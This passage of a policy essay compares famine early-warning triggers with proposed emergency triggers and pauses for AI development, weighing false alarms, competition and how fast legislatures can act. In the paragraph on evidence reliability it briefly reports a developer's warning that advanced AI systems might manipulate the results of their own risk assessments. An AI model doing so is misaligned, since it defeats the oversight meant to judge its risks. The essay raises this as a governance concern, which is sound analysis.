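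The remedy is also much less clear for AI than for famine. Aid agencies know that food, clean water, cash and treatment keep people alive, even when they cannot deliver them. Under OpenAI's framework, the company would respond to Critical self-improvement by halting development until it has specified safeguards, so the framework does not yet contain the remedy. Anthropic says it cannot give highly specific details in advance about which protections will be needed. An AI trigger would therefore mostly give developers and governments more time, and its value would depend on how they used that time.

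Slowing AI could also delay large benefits, even when the alarm is correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that technology raised average incomes by around 1 percent a year over the past century, which multiplies incomes by 2.7 in a hundred years. If AI did compress a century of progress into a decade, the delayed benefits would be enormous and would include new medicines. A donor deciding on drought relief in Wajir could compare two sums of money, but for AI there is no agreed figure for either the harm avoided or the benefit delayed, so nobody can calculate how many false alarms would be worth accepting.

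Competition also changes the incentives. A donor that sends aid early and turns out to be wrong has wasted some money but given its rivals no advantage, whereas a developer that pauses may lose its lead.

The evidence may become less reliable as AI improves. Interference with famine data comes from governments and armed groups, not from the drought itself. Anthropic's policy warns that, at its automation threshold, AI systems might carry out much of the research behind the risk assessment and be capable of manipulating the results. A panel would then need evidence from sources other than the models under review, and such evidence would become scarcer as AI did more of the research.

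### The case against an emergency trigger

A critic could accept all the measurements and still oppose a trigger, because gradual change gives people time to adapt through ordinary means such as product regulation, courts, insurance and elections. If AI progress speeds up by a few percent a quarter, legislators can revise the rules each year with better information than any panel had in advance. An emergency trigger would give a small group great power based on disputed numbers. It might also encourage everyone to neglect growing harms until an emergency is declared, as donors did with famine.

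The main question is how fast AI changes compared with the institutions that govern it. Suppose a legislature needs two years to pass a law. If the relevant capability doubles every 12 months, it will grow fourfold in that time, which a well-drafted law might allow for. If it doubles every three months, it will grow 256-fold, so a change that is smooth from week to week can still be far too fast for a legislature. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, and the answer may differ between capabilities.

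MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much of the preparation has little downside if the acceleration never comes. Conditional commitments, which take effect only when some tripwire is reached, need not slow development before then, though they do require designing and running tests. They compare waiting for certainty to trying to buy home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door. This is a good defence of measurement, security and planning, but a weaker defence of a halt, which would be expensive once triggered. The comparison also assumes that the warning is not a false alarm.

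The critic's worry about waiting is justified for a scheme with a single dramatic threshold, but has less force if the first levels already trigger substantial work. The worry about power is harder to answer. Short expiry dates and published reasons would limit a panel's power, but at level 4 the panel could still stop the work of some of the world's most valuable companies. A government could reasonably adopt levels 1 and 2 now and leave the legislature to decide on levels 3 and 4, provided it also set a deadline for the vote.

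### Which lessons carry over

The lessons about procedure carry over best because they depend on how institutions behave, not on hunger. Officials and executives in either field can find reasons to wait for more evidence, and an AI company has a stronger motive to wait than most donors because it earns money by continuing. Fixing the action in advance and having an outsider judge whether a developer has reached the threshold therefore matter more for AI than for famine. So does a rule for missing data, because developers own most of the evidence. Separate statements for "likely" and "cannot rule out" are useful in both fields, as OpenAI's two announcements about Astra showed.

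The famine thresholds themselves do not carry over to AI. Analysts can defend a death rate as the final test of a famine because they know what it measures and because relief can still save many of the survivors. A test for AI that required proof of mass harm might leave no time to act, and the harm might be irreversible. The IPC's requirement that hunger, malnutrition and deaths all cross their thresholds has no good equivalent either, because the AI indicators measure very different things and several come from the same companies.

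The case for inexpensive early action applies only partly to AI. Better security and regular reporting are worth having at almost any pace of progress, just as a repaired well is useful even without a drought. Whether a pause is worthwhile depends much more on the pace. Drought planners can compare the price of a borehole with the price of trucking water, but nobody has a comparable estimate for a month without new AI training, so we can't tell from the famine record how readily governments should impose a pause.
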